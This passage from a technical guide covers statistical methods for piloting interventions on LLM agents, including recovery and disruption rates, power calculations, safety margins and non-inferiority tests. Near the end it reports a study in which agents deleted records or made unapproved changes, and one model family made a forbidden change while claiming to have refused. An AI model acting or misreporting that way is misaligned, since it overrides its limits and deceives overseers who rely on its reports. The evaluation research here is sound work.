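The targeted method did much better with a single attempt. It replayed the recorded run up to a step where a monitor had found signs of trouble, such as repeated actions or a neglected constraint, and added advice about that problem. Its advantage over the random-step control appeared in all three systems and is too large for replaying alone to explain. Luan and colleagues changed both the choice of step and the advice, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They tested the repair methods only on failed runs, so they could measure a recovery rate but not a disruption rate.

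Shi and Assunção explain why an accurate alarm may be a poor guide to when a retry will work. In their version of the example with easy and hard tasks, 90% of failures occur on hard tasks, where a retry succeeds only 10% of the time. The other failures are bad luck on easy tasks, and a retry fixes 90% of them. An alarm that recognises hard tasks therefore flags the failures that a retry rarely fixes and misses the ones a retry would usually fix.

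### Controls for chance and their limits

**An identical-arm comparison** measures c directly. The team runs the baseline twice on the pilot's tasks, counts recoveries and disruptions between the two sets, and compares these counts with those for the intervention. If the baseline sets show far more recoveries than disruptions, or the reverse, something other than chance may have caused the difference, such as a change to the model version or a website. The comparison needs an extra set of baseline runs unless the team already has repeats.

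Subtracting the chance counts from the observed counts doesn't give the number of recoveries and disruptions that the intervention caused. Suppose an intervention raises the probability of success from 50% to 70% on every task. Out of 100 pairs, about 35 are recoveries and 15 are disruptions, while a comparison of two identical arms has about 25 of each. Subtracting leaves 10 recoveries and minus 10 disruptions. These give the correct net effect of 20 points, but a count of disruptions can't be negative. The result is negative because the intervention prevented some of the failures that chance would have caused. The intervention also has a disruption rate of 30% (15 of about 50 baseline successes), even though it makes success more likely on every task.

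Repeating only the baselines takes fewer runs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that ran eight baseline settings three times each to estimate how much their results varied, then used that estimate to judge modified agents that had run only once. This assumes that the modification doesn't change how much an agent's results vary, which is risky for interventions like those on HotPotQA, which turned immediate answers into long searches. As a check, the experiment also repeated nine modified settings.

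A **plain-rerun control**, the placebo for retries, needs the same budget in tokens or money as the intervention. It is needed even when the second attempt uses a different model. In another of Shi and Assunção's examples, model A solves every issue with probability 0.7 and model B with probability 0.6. Trying A and then B solves 88% of issues, but trying A twice solves 91%, so the improvement over a single attempt is not evidence that switching models helps.

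Like best-of-two selection, rerunning a task is practical only if the task is safe to repeat and there is a way to tell whether a run succeeded. In the experiment by Luan and colleagues, the benchmark's grader identified successes, but a deployed agent may have no equivalent.

Running each task several times lets the team compare success rates instead of single outcomes. These rates are steadier, but they still vary by chance. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tests this by restoring checkpoints saved during agents' runs and continuing from each one in two sets of eight runs. The two sets had the same number of successes at only 15 of 30 checkpoints, although their success rates differed by more than 25 percentage points at just one.

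**Fixed seeds and greedy decoding** are meant to remove the randomness. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so reusing it should reproduce the same random choices. Greedy decoding, usually set as "temperature 0", makes the model always choose the most probable next token. Neither guarantees identical runs, because small rounding differences in the hardware and changes in how a server groups requests can alter which token is most probable. A team that uses a hosted model can't control these things or be sure that the provider hasn't changed the model. The two Django runs that ended differently were at temperature 0, as were the reruns in which half of the earlier successes failed.

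Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature 0 mostly delayed the point at which runs diverged. For DeepSWE-preview in the team's own harness, the median moved from the 5th token to the 56th, but the success rates varied as much as before. The average success rate also fell from 31.4% at the recommended setting to 20.4%. A pilot at temperature 0 would have tested a noticeably worse agent than the one a company would deploy. (For another model, Devstral-2, the setting made almost no difference.)

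Perfect reproducibility wouldn't solve the problem either. Even with the same seed, adding an irrelevant sentence to the record could change the agent's later actions, just as "check" instead of "search" did. The team would get the same recovery every time it repeated that pair, but the recovery could still be an accident of the wording.

### Why a random agent has no fixed set of recoveries

Calling a recovery "true" assumes that a task has one fixed outcome without the intervention and one with it. If the agent's behavior varies randomly between runs, the task instead has a probability of success in each condition, and a matched pair contains one sampled outcome from each.

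Suppose an agent attempts a task twice without a warning and twice with it, succeeding once and failing once in each condition. If the team pairs success with success and failure with failure, it finds no recoveries or disruptions, but if it pairs each success with a failure, it finds one of each. The net effect is zero either way, and nothing about the runs makes either pairing correct. Averaging over all possible pairings removes the arbitrary choice, but the resulting r and d still include the agent's randomness.

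Shared-state branching removes differences that arise before the intervention, but what happens after the branch is still random, so each saved point has only a probability of success. More runs give more precise estimates of that probability with and without the intervention, but they don't establish how often the same run would have failed without it and succeeded with it. Tian and Pearl's limits apply here too. If a task succeeds half the time in both conditions, the intervention might affect none of the runs, or it might turn every failure into a success and every success into a failure.

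A team can test whether an advantage on a particular task recurs in new runs. Shi and Assunção tested this for issues that the weaker of their two models solved and the stronger one didn't. They identified these cases in one half of the runs and checked whether they recurred in the other half. If luck and general ability were the only causes, 19% would have recurred, but 44% did. The weaker model therefore had a real advantage on some issues, though the recurring cases involved only about 15 of the 522. A pilot with repeated runs could split its runs the same way and check which recoveries and disruptions recur, to find the tasks where the intervention reliably changes the chance of success.

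## How many tasks and repeated runs a pilot needs

A pilot of 50 tasks will usually detect an intervention that lowers an agent's success rate by 26 percentage points. It will nearly always miss a change of 4 points, which takes about 880 tasks to detect reliably. Repeating the same tasks also adds data, but repeats are less useful than new tasks for estimating how the intervention will do in regular use.

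### Each rate uses only part of the data

The recovery rate r is estimated only from baseline failures, and the disruption rate d only from baseline successes. In a pilot of 50 tasks, at least one of the two rates is therefore estimated from at most 25 tasks, and usually fewer. Even 25 tasks give only a rough estimate. If the intervention spoils 5 of 25 baseline successes, the estimate of d is 20%, with a 95% interval from 9% to 39%.

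The shortage is worse for agents that nearly always fail or nearly always succeed. To collect at least 30 baseline failures and 30 baseline successes, a team needs about 60 tasks if the agent succeeds half the time, 300 if it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and 600 if it succeeds 95% of the time. A team will therefore learn little about recoveries if its agent usually succeeds, or about disruptions if it usually fails. Adding easier or harder tasks would enlarge the smaller group, but the measured recovery or disruption rate would then partly reflect tasks that the agent won't meet in use.

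The usual error bar, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, also tends to be too narrow for small groups, which is why Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against it in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. If an intervention spoils none of 16 baseline successes, the usual formula gives a disruption rate of exactly 0%, with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which copes better with small counts, runs from 0% to 19%.

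### The ALFWorld pilot with error bars

The ALFWorld pilot by Vasudev and colleagues had 150 matched pairs, from 50 tasks with three random seeds each. The counts reconstructed earlier are 16 baseline successes, 16 recoveries and nine disruptions. The reported baseline of 10.7% ± 1.9% supports these counts, since 4, 6 and 6 successes in three passes over the 50 tasks give that mean and standard deviation, but the counts still rest on rounded figures.

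| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption rate d | 9/16 = 56% | 33% to 77% |
| Recovery rate r | 16/134 = 12% | 7% to 19% |
| Break-even failure rate p* | 82% | about 71% to 90% |
| Net effect Δ | +4.7 points | about −2 to +11 points |

The pilot passed the deployment rule because the agent's failure rate, 89%, was above the break-even rate of 82%. But 89% is inside the interval for the break-even rate, so the data don't establish that the failure rate was above break-even. The interval for the net effect also includes a small loss.

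Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 150 pairs as independent when they come from only 50 tasks, each run three times. If the agent can do a task, it will probably succeed on more than one seed, so the 16 baseline successes could come from as few as six tasks. In the extreme case, where all three pairs from a task gave the same result, the pilot would contain only 50 independent observations, and the interval for the net effect would run from about −7 to +16 points. The correct interval is somewhere between this one and the one that assumes independence.

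The baseline gives some evidence of this problem. If the 150 runs were independent, the 95% interval for the baseline success rate would be 7% to 17%, but the agent succeeded in only 5.8% of runs on the full set of 202 tasks. The pilot and the full evaluation may also have differed in other ways. Vasudev and colleagues use a safer method for their significance tests, a bootstrap that resamples tasks. It draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set thousands of times, allowing duplicates, and measures how much the result changes. Keeping all the repeats of a task together prevents the analysis from counting them as new tasks.

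### McNemar's test and the number of tasks

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether recoveries and disruptions differ by more than chance would explain. It uses only the discordant pairs and treats them as coin flips, since a useless intervention is equally likely to produce either kind. For the ALFWorld pilot's split of 16 to 9, the exact p-value is 0.23, which is weak evidence of any effect. (This is twice the 11% given earlier, because the test counts uneven splits in both directions.)

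With five or fewer discordant pairs, the test can't reach the conventional cutoff of 0.05, even if every pair changes in the same direction. Five recoveries and no disruptions give a p-value of 0.06, while six recoveries and no disruptions give 0.03.

The number of tasks a pilot needs depends on the true net effect Δ and on the share of pairs that are discordant, q. For 80% power with a two-sided cutoff of 0.05, and one matched pair per task, it is approximately

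n = (1.96·√q + 0.84·√(q − Δ²))² / Δ²

The 1.96 comes from the cutoff and the 0.84 from the power. For small effects, the number of tasks needed is about 7.85·q/Δ², so halving the effect quadruples it and halving the share of discordant pairs halves it.

| True net effect | Discordant pairs | Tasks needed for 80% power | Chance that 50 tasks detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26-point loss | 34% | 37 | 90% |
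| 10 points either way | 20% | 155 | 24% |
| 4.7-point gain | 17% | 600 | 6% |
| 4 points either way | 18% | 880 | 5% |

The last column uses the exact test, which is a little stricter than the formula. The top row matches the reconstructed results for MiniMax-M2.1 with calibrated rollback on HotPotQA, and the third row matches the ALFWorld pilot. The bottom row has the same rates as the 100-question HotPotQA example with 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions.

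A pilot of fifty tasks can therefore reveal a collapse but can't confirm a small gain. In the bottom row, the chance of detecting the effect is no better than the 5% false-alarm rate the test allows. These results support Vasudev and colleagues' main practical claim, that a small pilot can prevent severe regressions, but they don't support using the same pilot to approve an intervention expected to help by a few points. For some agents, their larger evaluation also had less power than they state. They put the smallest detectable change on HotPotQA at 5 points, but with 18% discordant pairs, even 300 independent pairs would reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more.

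Small gains take far fewer pairs to detect when a low share of pairs is discordant. The refresh rule that Xiao and colleagues tested had 11 recoveries and two disruptions in 300 runs, so only 4.3% of pairs were discordant. Detecting its gain of 3 points takes about 375 pairs. If 18% of pairs had been discordant, detecting the same gain would have taken nearly 1,600. An intervention that rarely acts therefore needs fewer pairs to test, provided the agent is also consistent from run to run. An identical-arm comparison before the pilot gives a first guess at q.

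Testing both conditions on the same tasks greatly reduces the number of runs needed. To distinguish a 58% success rate from a 54% one using different tasks in each condition, a team needs about 2,400 tasks per condition, or 4,800 runs. If both conditions use the same tasks and their outcomes differ on 18% of them, the team needs 880 tasks, or 1,760 runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing paired differences for this reason whenever two models answer the same questions.

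### More tasks or more repeats

A pilot's result varies for two reasons. The intervention helps on some tasks more than on others, so a different sample of tasks would give a different average. Outcomes also change from run to run on the same task. If v is the variance of the true effect between tasks, and w is the variance between repeated pairs on one task, then a pilot with n tasks and K pairs per task has

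variance of the estimated net effect = (v + w/K)/n

Adding tasks shrinks both parts, but adding repeats shrinks only the second. For example, suppose the true effect has a standard deviation of 20 points between tasks (v = 0.04) and w is 0.18, the value two sets of baseline runs would give if 18% of outcomes changed by chance. A team that can run 150 pairs gets a standard error of 3.8 points from 150 tasks run once and 4.5 points from 50 tasks run three times. With 500 pairs, the gap is wider, at 2.1 points for 500 tasks run once and 3.4 points for 50 tasks run ten times. No number of repeats on those 50 tasks would bring the standard error below 2.8 points.

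That limit applies only to claims about tasks in general. If the team wants to know how the intervention does on only these 50 tasks, v drops out of the formula, and ten repeats bring the standard error down to 1.9 points.

Nguyen reports a test of a small coding agent with and without an added sub-agent step, on 128 tasks with four repeats each. The agent succeeded in 118 of 512 runs with the step and 97 without it, a gain of 4.1 percentage points. That gain is 2.9 standard deviations when only run-to-run noise is counted, so the new version is very probably better on those 128 tasks. But the tasks came from only 19 code repositories, and results on tasks from the same repository tend to be correlated. A test that accounted for this gave a one-sided p-value of 0.04, above the required threshold of 0.025. Three repositories with 27 of the tasks accounted for most of the net gain, so the gain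 might well have been smaller on another set of repositories.

Published power tables for agents mostly cover repeated runs on a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many complete passes over a 500-task coding benchmark are needed per agent to detect a difference between two agents with 80% power. At the typical noise they measured, a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. The number needed for a 1-point difference ranges from eight for the most consistent agent to 51 for the least consistent. One pass is enough to detect a 10-point difference.

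So few passes are enough only because each one covers 500 tasks. Nine passes take 4,500 runs per agent. On a similar set of 50 tasks, the noise between passes would be about three times as large, and detecting a 2-point difference would take nearly 90 passes, which is roughly the same number of runs. The calculation applies only to the benchmark's 500 tasks, since both agents attempt the same ones in every pass.

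*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related calculation for systems that improve an agent automatically. Such a system writes new prompts, advice or harness code, tests the agent with them, and keeps what scores higher. Each run of the system produces different text, which adds to the variation from the agent's own randomness when two systems are compared. In nine papers, the median lead over the strongest competitor was 3.4 points. To detect a lead of that size, a study would have to run each system from scratch about five times on a spreadsheet benchmark, 10 on one about government documents, 19 on ALFWorld and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Detecting a lead of 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench would take 181 runs of each system. A team faces this extra variation if it pilots a method for generating warnings rather than one fixed warning.

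Repeating runs is still more useful than adding tasks when a team has few realistic tasks, say 60, or when each task takes days to prepare but only minutes to run. Repeats are also necessary to measure changes that occur by chance and to find individual tasks where the intervention reliably helps.

Many repeated runs are wasted on tasks whose outcome never changes. In Nguyen's comparison of five prompt formats, the outcome never changed on 148 of the 231 tasks.

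Dropping unproductive tasks after seeing the results can make a useless change much more likely to pass. Nguyen simulated a test that normally passed a useless change less than 2% of the time. When the simulated team dropped the worst tasks after seeing the outcomes, the rate rose to 32% with 72 tasks and 41% with 200. A team can avoid this by choosing tasks from earlier baseline runs and then collecting new baseline runs for the pilot. The result will apply only to tasks of that kind. Extending it to all tasks requires an assumption about the ones left out, for instance that the intervention wouldn't have led to success on any that seemed hopeless.

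### Choosing the best of several variants

Teams often try several versions of an intervention and keep the one that scores highest. On average, the winner's score is then higher than its true performance, because a version is more likely to win if chance raised its score.

Nguyen measured this effect over three attempts to improve the same coding agent. The second and third attempts began with small trials on 15 or 16 tasks to find variants that didn't work. All three attempts had a screen, in which several variants and the unchanged agent each ran twice on 48 tasks. The variant with the most successes went on to a confirmation on tasks outside the screen. Nguyen fixed the rule for passing in advance. It required a gain of at least 3.45 points and a one-sided p-value of at most 0.025, and it set conditions on running time and on how many repositories improved.

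| What changed | Variants screened | Lead in the screen | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (one variant changed a token limit instead) | 5 | +6.2 points | −0.35 points |
| Way of editing files | 2 | +1.0 points | −0.39 points |
| Added sub-agent step | 2 | +5.2 points | +4.10 points |

None of the three passed. Nguyen calculates that if every variant were identical to the baseline, the best of five would lead it by 2.4 points on average in a screen of this size, and the best of two by 1.2 points. Under the same assumption, the probability of a lead at least as large as the one observed was 9% in the first screen, 59% in the second and 10% in the third.

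All five variants beat the baseline in the first screen, but this is weaker evidence than five independent wins. Each variant was compared with the same baseline result, which was the lowest of the three baseline sessions on those tasks. When a team compares several variants with one set of baseline runs, chance variation in those runs shifts every variant's estimated lead in the same direction.

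Smaller trials were even less reliable. One variant had the best result in a 15-task trial, with seven successes, and then did worse than the baseline in its screen. Nguyen recommends using screens, which take few runs, to catch broken builds and choose a candidate, and estimates that ranking variants properly would take about nine times as many runs. Confirmations are hard to repeat because each one needs fresh tasks. Nguyen used the same 128 tasks for the second and third confirmations, and designed the third candidate after seeing the second result, so the third confirmation was not entirely fresh.

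A change that fails confirmation may still be useful. Nguyen estimated in advance that the test of the third candidate, the sub-agent step, would detect a true gain of the required size only about half the time. The step may be a real improvement that takes a larger test to detect.

Zeng and colleagues found the same problem inside automated improvement systems. They took 100 pieces of written advice for a command-line agent and used many runs to measure how good each piece was. When a rule chose between two pieces after a single attempt with each, it picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. They also tracked two systems that repeatedly kept whichever version scored higher. By the systems' own scores, the agents improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers retested the same versions with eight attempts per task, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. A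 separate pool of 100 pieces varied in quality more than chance could explain, so better advice did exist, but one attempt per task was too noisy to find it.

Rollback performed best in the ALFWorld pilot, but its gain shrank from 4.7 points there to one or two in the full evaluation. Selection may also help explain this drop. If the pilot compared the same four variants as the full evaluation, the best one would have led by about 2.4 points on average even if none of them had any effect.

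### A pilot of 20 tasks

Jin and colleagues found that 20 labelled tasks can be enough for a useful decision. For each of 20 combinations of a benchmark and a set of written advice (or none), they compared a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with a stronger one, GPT-5.6-sol, on 20 tasks. They then used the higher-scoring model for the whole benchmark. They averaged the results over 200 random choices of pilot tasks.

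| Policy | Average score | Cost per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the small model | 42.3 | $0.00 |
| Always the stronger model | 53.5 | $8.32 |
| 20-task pilot | 57.4 | $5.31 |
| Perfect choice | 58.1 | $4.89 |

The pilot did better than always using the stronger model because the stronger model was worse for some combinations, often by a lot. Choosing a model is also easier than confirming a gain. The team has to use one of the two models, so it only needs to identify the better one, and a mistake matters little when they are nearly equal. With 20 tasks, a 20-point difference and 30% discordant pairs, the better option scores higher about 94% of the time. With a 2-point difference and 20% discordant pairs, it scores higher about 48% of the time, and about one pilot in five ends in a tie.

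The same procedure gained almost nothing when the choice was between two harnesses. The richer harness fed errors back to the agent and allowed up to three retries. Always using it gave an average score of 48.6 at a cost of $6.76 per 1,000 tasks, while choosing with a 20-task pilot gave 48.8 at $7.40. Perfect choices would have reached only 49.0, because the richer harness was rarely worse. Choosing between harnesses is closer to deciding on an intervention, where one option is usually a modified version of the other.

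Both results come from replaying saved runs, and the costs exclude labelling the pilot tasks and running the small model. The final scores also include the pilot tasks (20 of 124 on the mathematics benchmark, for example), which slightly favours the pilot. With 50 pilot tasks, the average score came within 0.2 to 0.4 points of perfect choice for every decision studied, though the pilot cost more.

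### Stopping early

If a team applies the ordinary significance test repeatedly during a pilot and stops as soon as the result looks convincing, it raises the chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced looks and a cutoff of 0.05 at each, that chance rises from 5% to about 14%. Adding 20 more tasks because the first 50 were "almost significant" also raises it, for the same reason.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of tasks in advance and test once. A team that wants to look five times can instead use a stricter cutoff of about 0.016 at each look, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. Other tests are designed to stay valid however often the team checks. Zeng and colleagues cite one called PACE, built for deciding when a self-improving agent should accept a change.

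If the team can end the pilot early only by rejecting the intervention, checking the results extra times can't raise the chance of deploying something useless. It does raise the chance of rejecting something good, but that may be acceptable when runs are expensive or the damage is obvious. At the reconstructed rates for MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA, the first 20 tasks would produce about six disruptions and one recovery, and few teams would want to run the other 30.

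### Using a pilot to plan a larger study

Clinical researchers have long warned against using a pilot's estimated effect to calculate the sample size for the main study. Kraemer, Mintz and colleagues (2006), in *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations for Study Proposals*, argue that researchers who do this are likely to abandon worthwhile studies when the pilot underestimates the effect by chance, and to make the studies they do run too small because the pilot overestimated it.

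The ALFWorld figures show the second problem. Detecting a gain of 4.7 points with 17% discordant pairs takes about 600 tasks. The better of the two rollback results in the full evaluation was a gain of only 2.1 points. If that is the true gain and the share of discordant pairs is the same, a study of 600 tasks would detect it only about a quarter of the time, and 80% power would require about 3,000 tasks.

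A better starting point is the smallest gain that would justify the cost of the intervention, which the team can decide without pilot data. The pilot can give a rough estimate of the other input, the share of discordant pairs. Nine discordant pairs in 50 tasks give a share of 18%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 31%, so the number of tasks required could be anywhere from a little over half the calculated figure to nearly twice it.

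Leon, Davis and Kraemer (2011) argue in *The Role and Interpretation of Pilot Studies in Clinical Research* that a pilot's proper purpose is to find out whether the larger study is feasible. For an agent, that means checking that the harness restores the environment correctly between runs, that the grader handles unusual answers, that the detector fires at a reasonable rate, and that the runs finish within the budget. Twenty tasks are often enough to find a serious fault in any of these.

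## How to set a safety margin

A safety margin is how far beyond break-even a pilot's result must lie before the team deploys the intervention. Vasudev and colleagues advise teams to deploy only if the failure rate p exceeds the break-even rate p* "by a safety margin", but they give no number. Teams need a margin because a useless intervention passes break-even in over 40% of small pilots, and because a real gain can be too small to justify deployment. A team that plans to use the agent on tasks unlike those in the pilot needs a larger margin.

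### Four kinds of margin on the ALFWorld pilot

The ALFWorld pilot had 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions in 150 pairs, three from each of 50 tasks. The table applies several possible rules to these results under each of the two extreme assumptions used earlier, that the pairs are independent or that the three pairs from a task always agree.

| Rule for deployment | Independent pairs | Pairs from a task always agree |
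|---|---|---|
| p exceeds p* by at least 5 points | Deploy (gap of 7 points) | Deploy (gap of 7 points) |
| p exceeds p* by at least 10 points | Don't deploy | Don't deploy |
| One-sided 95% lower bound on Δ is above zero | Don't deploy (−0.8 points) | Don't deploy (−4.8 points) |
| Δ is positive with at least 90% probability | Deploy (92%) | Don't deploy (under 80%) |
| The intervention disrupts at most 2% of all runs | Don't deploy (6%) | Don't deploy (6%) |

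Requiring a fixed gap between p and p* is the most literal reading of the advice but the least useful, because the gain from a given gap depends on how often the intervention changes outcomes, as Δ = (r + d)(p − p*) shows. In the pilot, r + d is 0.68, so a 7-point gap raises success by 4.7 points. With the rates from Mistral-7B's review of its own answers, where r + d was 0.039, the same gap would raise success by less than 0.3 points. An intervention that rescues one failure in a thousand and disrupts nothing has a p* of zero. For an agent that fails 89% of the time, the gap is then 89 points, but the intervention raises success by only 0.09 points.

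A gap also takes no account of the size of the pilot. It would approve the same percentages from 15 pairs or 15,000.

A lower confidence bound on Δ fixes both problems. The team can require the bound to be above zero. The pilot's gain of 4.67 points has a standard error of 3.31 if the pairs are independent, so the one-sided 95% bound is 4.67 − 1.645 × 3.31, or about −0.8 points, which fails. A 90% bound on the same data is +0.4 and would pass, so the team has to choose the confidence level before the pilot. If it needs a gain of at least 2 points, it can require the bound to be above 2 instead.

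Some teams would rather know the probability that the intervention helps. This requires a prior, a statement of what the team believed before the pilot. If every split between recoveries and disruptions seemed equally likely beforehand, 16 recoveries against nine disruptions give a 92% probability that recoveries are truly more common. A sceptical team could start as if it had already seen ten of each, and would get about 85%. Both probabilities include gains as small as a hundredth of a point, so it is better to calculate the probability that Δ exceeds the smallest gain worth having. If that gain is 2 points, the probability is about 79%, assuming independent pairs and the first prior.

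A cap on disruptions limits how many runs that were going well can be disrupted, however many others the intervention rescues. Xiao and colleagues capped disruptions at 2% of runs with correct observations and chose the settings with the largest net gain within that cap. They applied the cap to the observed rate in 93 development tasks, so it allowed at most one disruption. Settings with a true disruption rate of 3% would still meet the cap nearly a quarter of the time.

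If an agent is erratic, a cap like this can rule out an intervention that has no effect, because a successful run sometimes fails when repeated. The cap is more workable for Xiao and colleagues, whose paired runs share a history and use greedy decoding. In other studies, it makes more sense to cap the drop in the overall success rate, or a specific bad event that is rare at baseline, such as deleting the wrong customer's record.

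### When a disruption costs more than a missed recovery

All the formulas so far treat a disruption and a recovery as equal and opposite. If a disruption costs λ times as much as a missed recovery, the average value of the intervention, measured in recoveries per run, is

p·r − λ·(1 − p)·d

and setting this to zero gives a new break-even failure rate:

p* = λd/(r + λd)

With λ = 2, each disruption counts as much as two recoveries, and the pilot's break-even failure rate rises from 82% to just over 90%. The agent failed in 89% of runs, so the result changes from favoring the intervention to opposing it. This is easier to see from the counts, since 16 recoveries minus twice the nine disruptions is −2. The result changes at λ = 16/9, or about 1.8.

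Doctors face the same calculation when they decide whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. In the notation of *Decision curve analysis revisited*, that probability is L/(L + P), where L is the loss from treating a healthy person and P the profit from treating a sick one. Replacing L with λd and P with r gives the formula above.

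A disruption and a missed recovery both end in a failed run, but one may be worse than the other. A disruption may be worse because users have stopped checking the tasks that the agent normally gets right, or because an interrupted agent leaves work half done. It may be less harmful if the runs that the intervention rescues are the most valuable ones. A team that doesn't know what λ should be can still calculate the value at which its decision would change, then judge whether the true value is likely to be higher.

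Which of two interventions scores higher can also depend on λ, the weight given to a disruption relative to a recovery. Xiao and colleagues used λ = 2 in their refresh rule, which produced 11 recoveries and two disruptions on the test runs. A simpler rule that refreshed about as often produced six recoveries and no disruptions. If these counts are taken at face value, the first rule scores higher than the simpler one only if λ is below 2.5.

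Tokens and delay further increase the gain an intervention needs. If a success is worth V and the intervention adds an average cost of k to each run, including the cost of running the detector when it never fires, the value above has to exceed k/V. For example, if a success is worth $2 and the intervention adds 6 cents per run, it needs a gain of 3 points to break even. The pilot's estimate of 4.7 points would cover that, but the one or two points that rollback gained in the full evaluation would not.

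Irreversible actions are hard to account for in a safety margin. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with emailing the wrong person. Two runs can be equally likely to fail but differ greatly in how much harm a failure would do. Ordinary grading doesn't capture this difference, because it counts a pair of runs that both fail as no change, even if the agent deleted something in only one of them.

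Such damage may not occur at all in a small pilot. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, compared company databases before and after 2,128 runs by nine models. The damage included deletions, which the agent's tools couldn't undo, and changes made without a required approval, which no later correction can authorise. No model did damage on every run of a task. In the development set, if a model sometimes did damage on a task, a single run of that task was free of damage 80% of the time. The most capable model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, damaged data on one task out of 20, in five of its 32 runs of that task. At that rate, three runs would show no damage about 60% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing damage at least once would require 18 runs.

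Khurdi also found one family of models that made the forbidden change while claiming to have refused. A grader that reads only the transcript would score those runs as safe. A team whose agent can delete records or send money therefore needs to do more than give such events a large λ. The pilot has to check the database's state, and the harness should block the action or ask a person to confirm it, whatever the pilot finds.

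### Non-inferiority testing

An intervention may be worth having even if it doesn't raise the success rate, for example because it saves tokens or prevents policy violations. The team can then use a non-inferiority test to check that it doesn't lower the success rate by more than a stated limit, M. The intervention passes if the lower confidence bound on Δ, the change in success rate, is above −M.

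This is different from finding no significant difference, which any sufficiently small pilot will do. With no true effect, 18% discordant pairs, a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the number of tasks needed is about

n = 6.18 × 0.18/M²

or 445 tasks for a 5-point limit and 111 for a 10-point limit. Fifty tasks are enough only for a limit of about 15 points. If the intervention truly helps, passing is easier. With a real gain of 3 points, about 175 tasks are enough for the 5-point limit.

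The method comes from drug trials, where it is often unethical to give sick patients a placebo. Researchers instead compare a new drug with an established one and try to show that it isn't much worse. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016), distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole effect of the established drug over placebo. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept, and it cannot exceed M1. In the case of reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug, earlier trials had shown that the established drug lowered deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1. The regulator decided that reteplase had to keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so the trial had to rule out an increase in deaths of 1.05 points.

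A pilot includes runs without the intervention, so it doesn't need M1 to replace a missing placebo group. But the idea behind M1 still matters when the baseline is low. The ALFWorld pilot passes a 5-point non-inferiority test under either assumption about the pairs, but the agent succeeded in only 10.7% of baseline runs. A loss of just under 5 points would therefore eliminate almost half of its successes, and a 10-point margin would allow it to lose nearly all of them.

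The FDA says its guidance doesn't cover using these tests to evaluate a drug's safety. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is a closer parallel. It includes "non-inferior safety", which means showing that a treatment doesn't raise the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable amount. The comparison can be with no treatment.

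The draft also warns against choosing an arbitrary margin just because a trial of feasible size can meet it. Agent studies have set their margins in several ways, and some come close to doing this. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, fixes it before seeing the data, and recommends a smaller one where wrong actions do more harm. *ETA* (2026) also fixes its margin before looking at the effect, but sets it to the largest difference found between runs that should not have differed. *Operon-S1* (2026) uses a multiple of the baseline's variation between rounds. Such variation helps show what a pilot can detect, but it doesn't determine how many lost refunds a company can tolerate, and a margin based on it widens as the agent becomes more erratic.

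Choosing the margin after seeing the data is worse than fixing it beforehand. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) reports choosing its 3-point margin this way, for a test on 542 tasks. After adjustment for multiple tests, two of its three p-values were 0.051, so a slightly different margin could have changed those two conclusions. *CoVeR* (2026) fixed a 2-point margin before its full run and met it on 2,911 questions. It also reports results for stricter margins.

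An intervention can fail the test because the pilot has too few tasks, so failure alone is not evidence of harm. *Stateful CARS* (2026) ran six variants of an experiment on the same 15 tasks, with a 10-point margin. Four of the six failed because their intervals were too wide, although the average difference across all of them was zero. The paper estimates that a conclusive test would need ten to a hundred times as many tasks.

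The FDA warns that careless work makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass, because errors tend to reduce the measured difference between the two groups. If a bug in the harness stops every warning from reaching the agent, for example, the two conditions are identical and the intervention will look harmless. Before accepting such a result, a team should check the records to confirm that the detector fired and the agent received the warning.

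A team with several concerns can combine the tests. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) tests for improvement on the measures a change is supposed to raise, and for non-inferiority on "guardrail" measures it must not damage. For an agent, the guardrails might be response time and the customer complaint rate.

### What zero observed harms can establish

If a pilot records no harmful events, the true rate is still probably above zero. The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on that rate at about 3/n after n runs with no event. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a new procedure, for series of more than 30 patients.

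The rule gives the highest rate h that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no events in n independent runs. That chance is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting it to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives h ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Xiao and colleagues' refresh rule never fired in 75 test runs with correct observations. By the rule of three, it could still fire in up to 4% of such runs, twice the 2% limit on harm. But most refreshes may do no harm. In an earlier experiment, refreshing every run immediately disrupted about 6% of the runs with correct observations. If that share applied here, the harm rate would be far below 2%. However, the runs that trigger the detector may be more fragile than average, so the test makes a harm rate below 2% likely but doesn't establish it. About 150 runs with no firings would establish it, because the harm rate can't exceed the firing rate.

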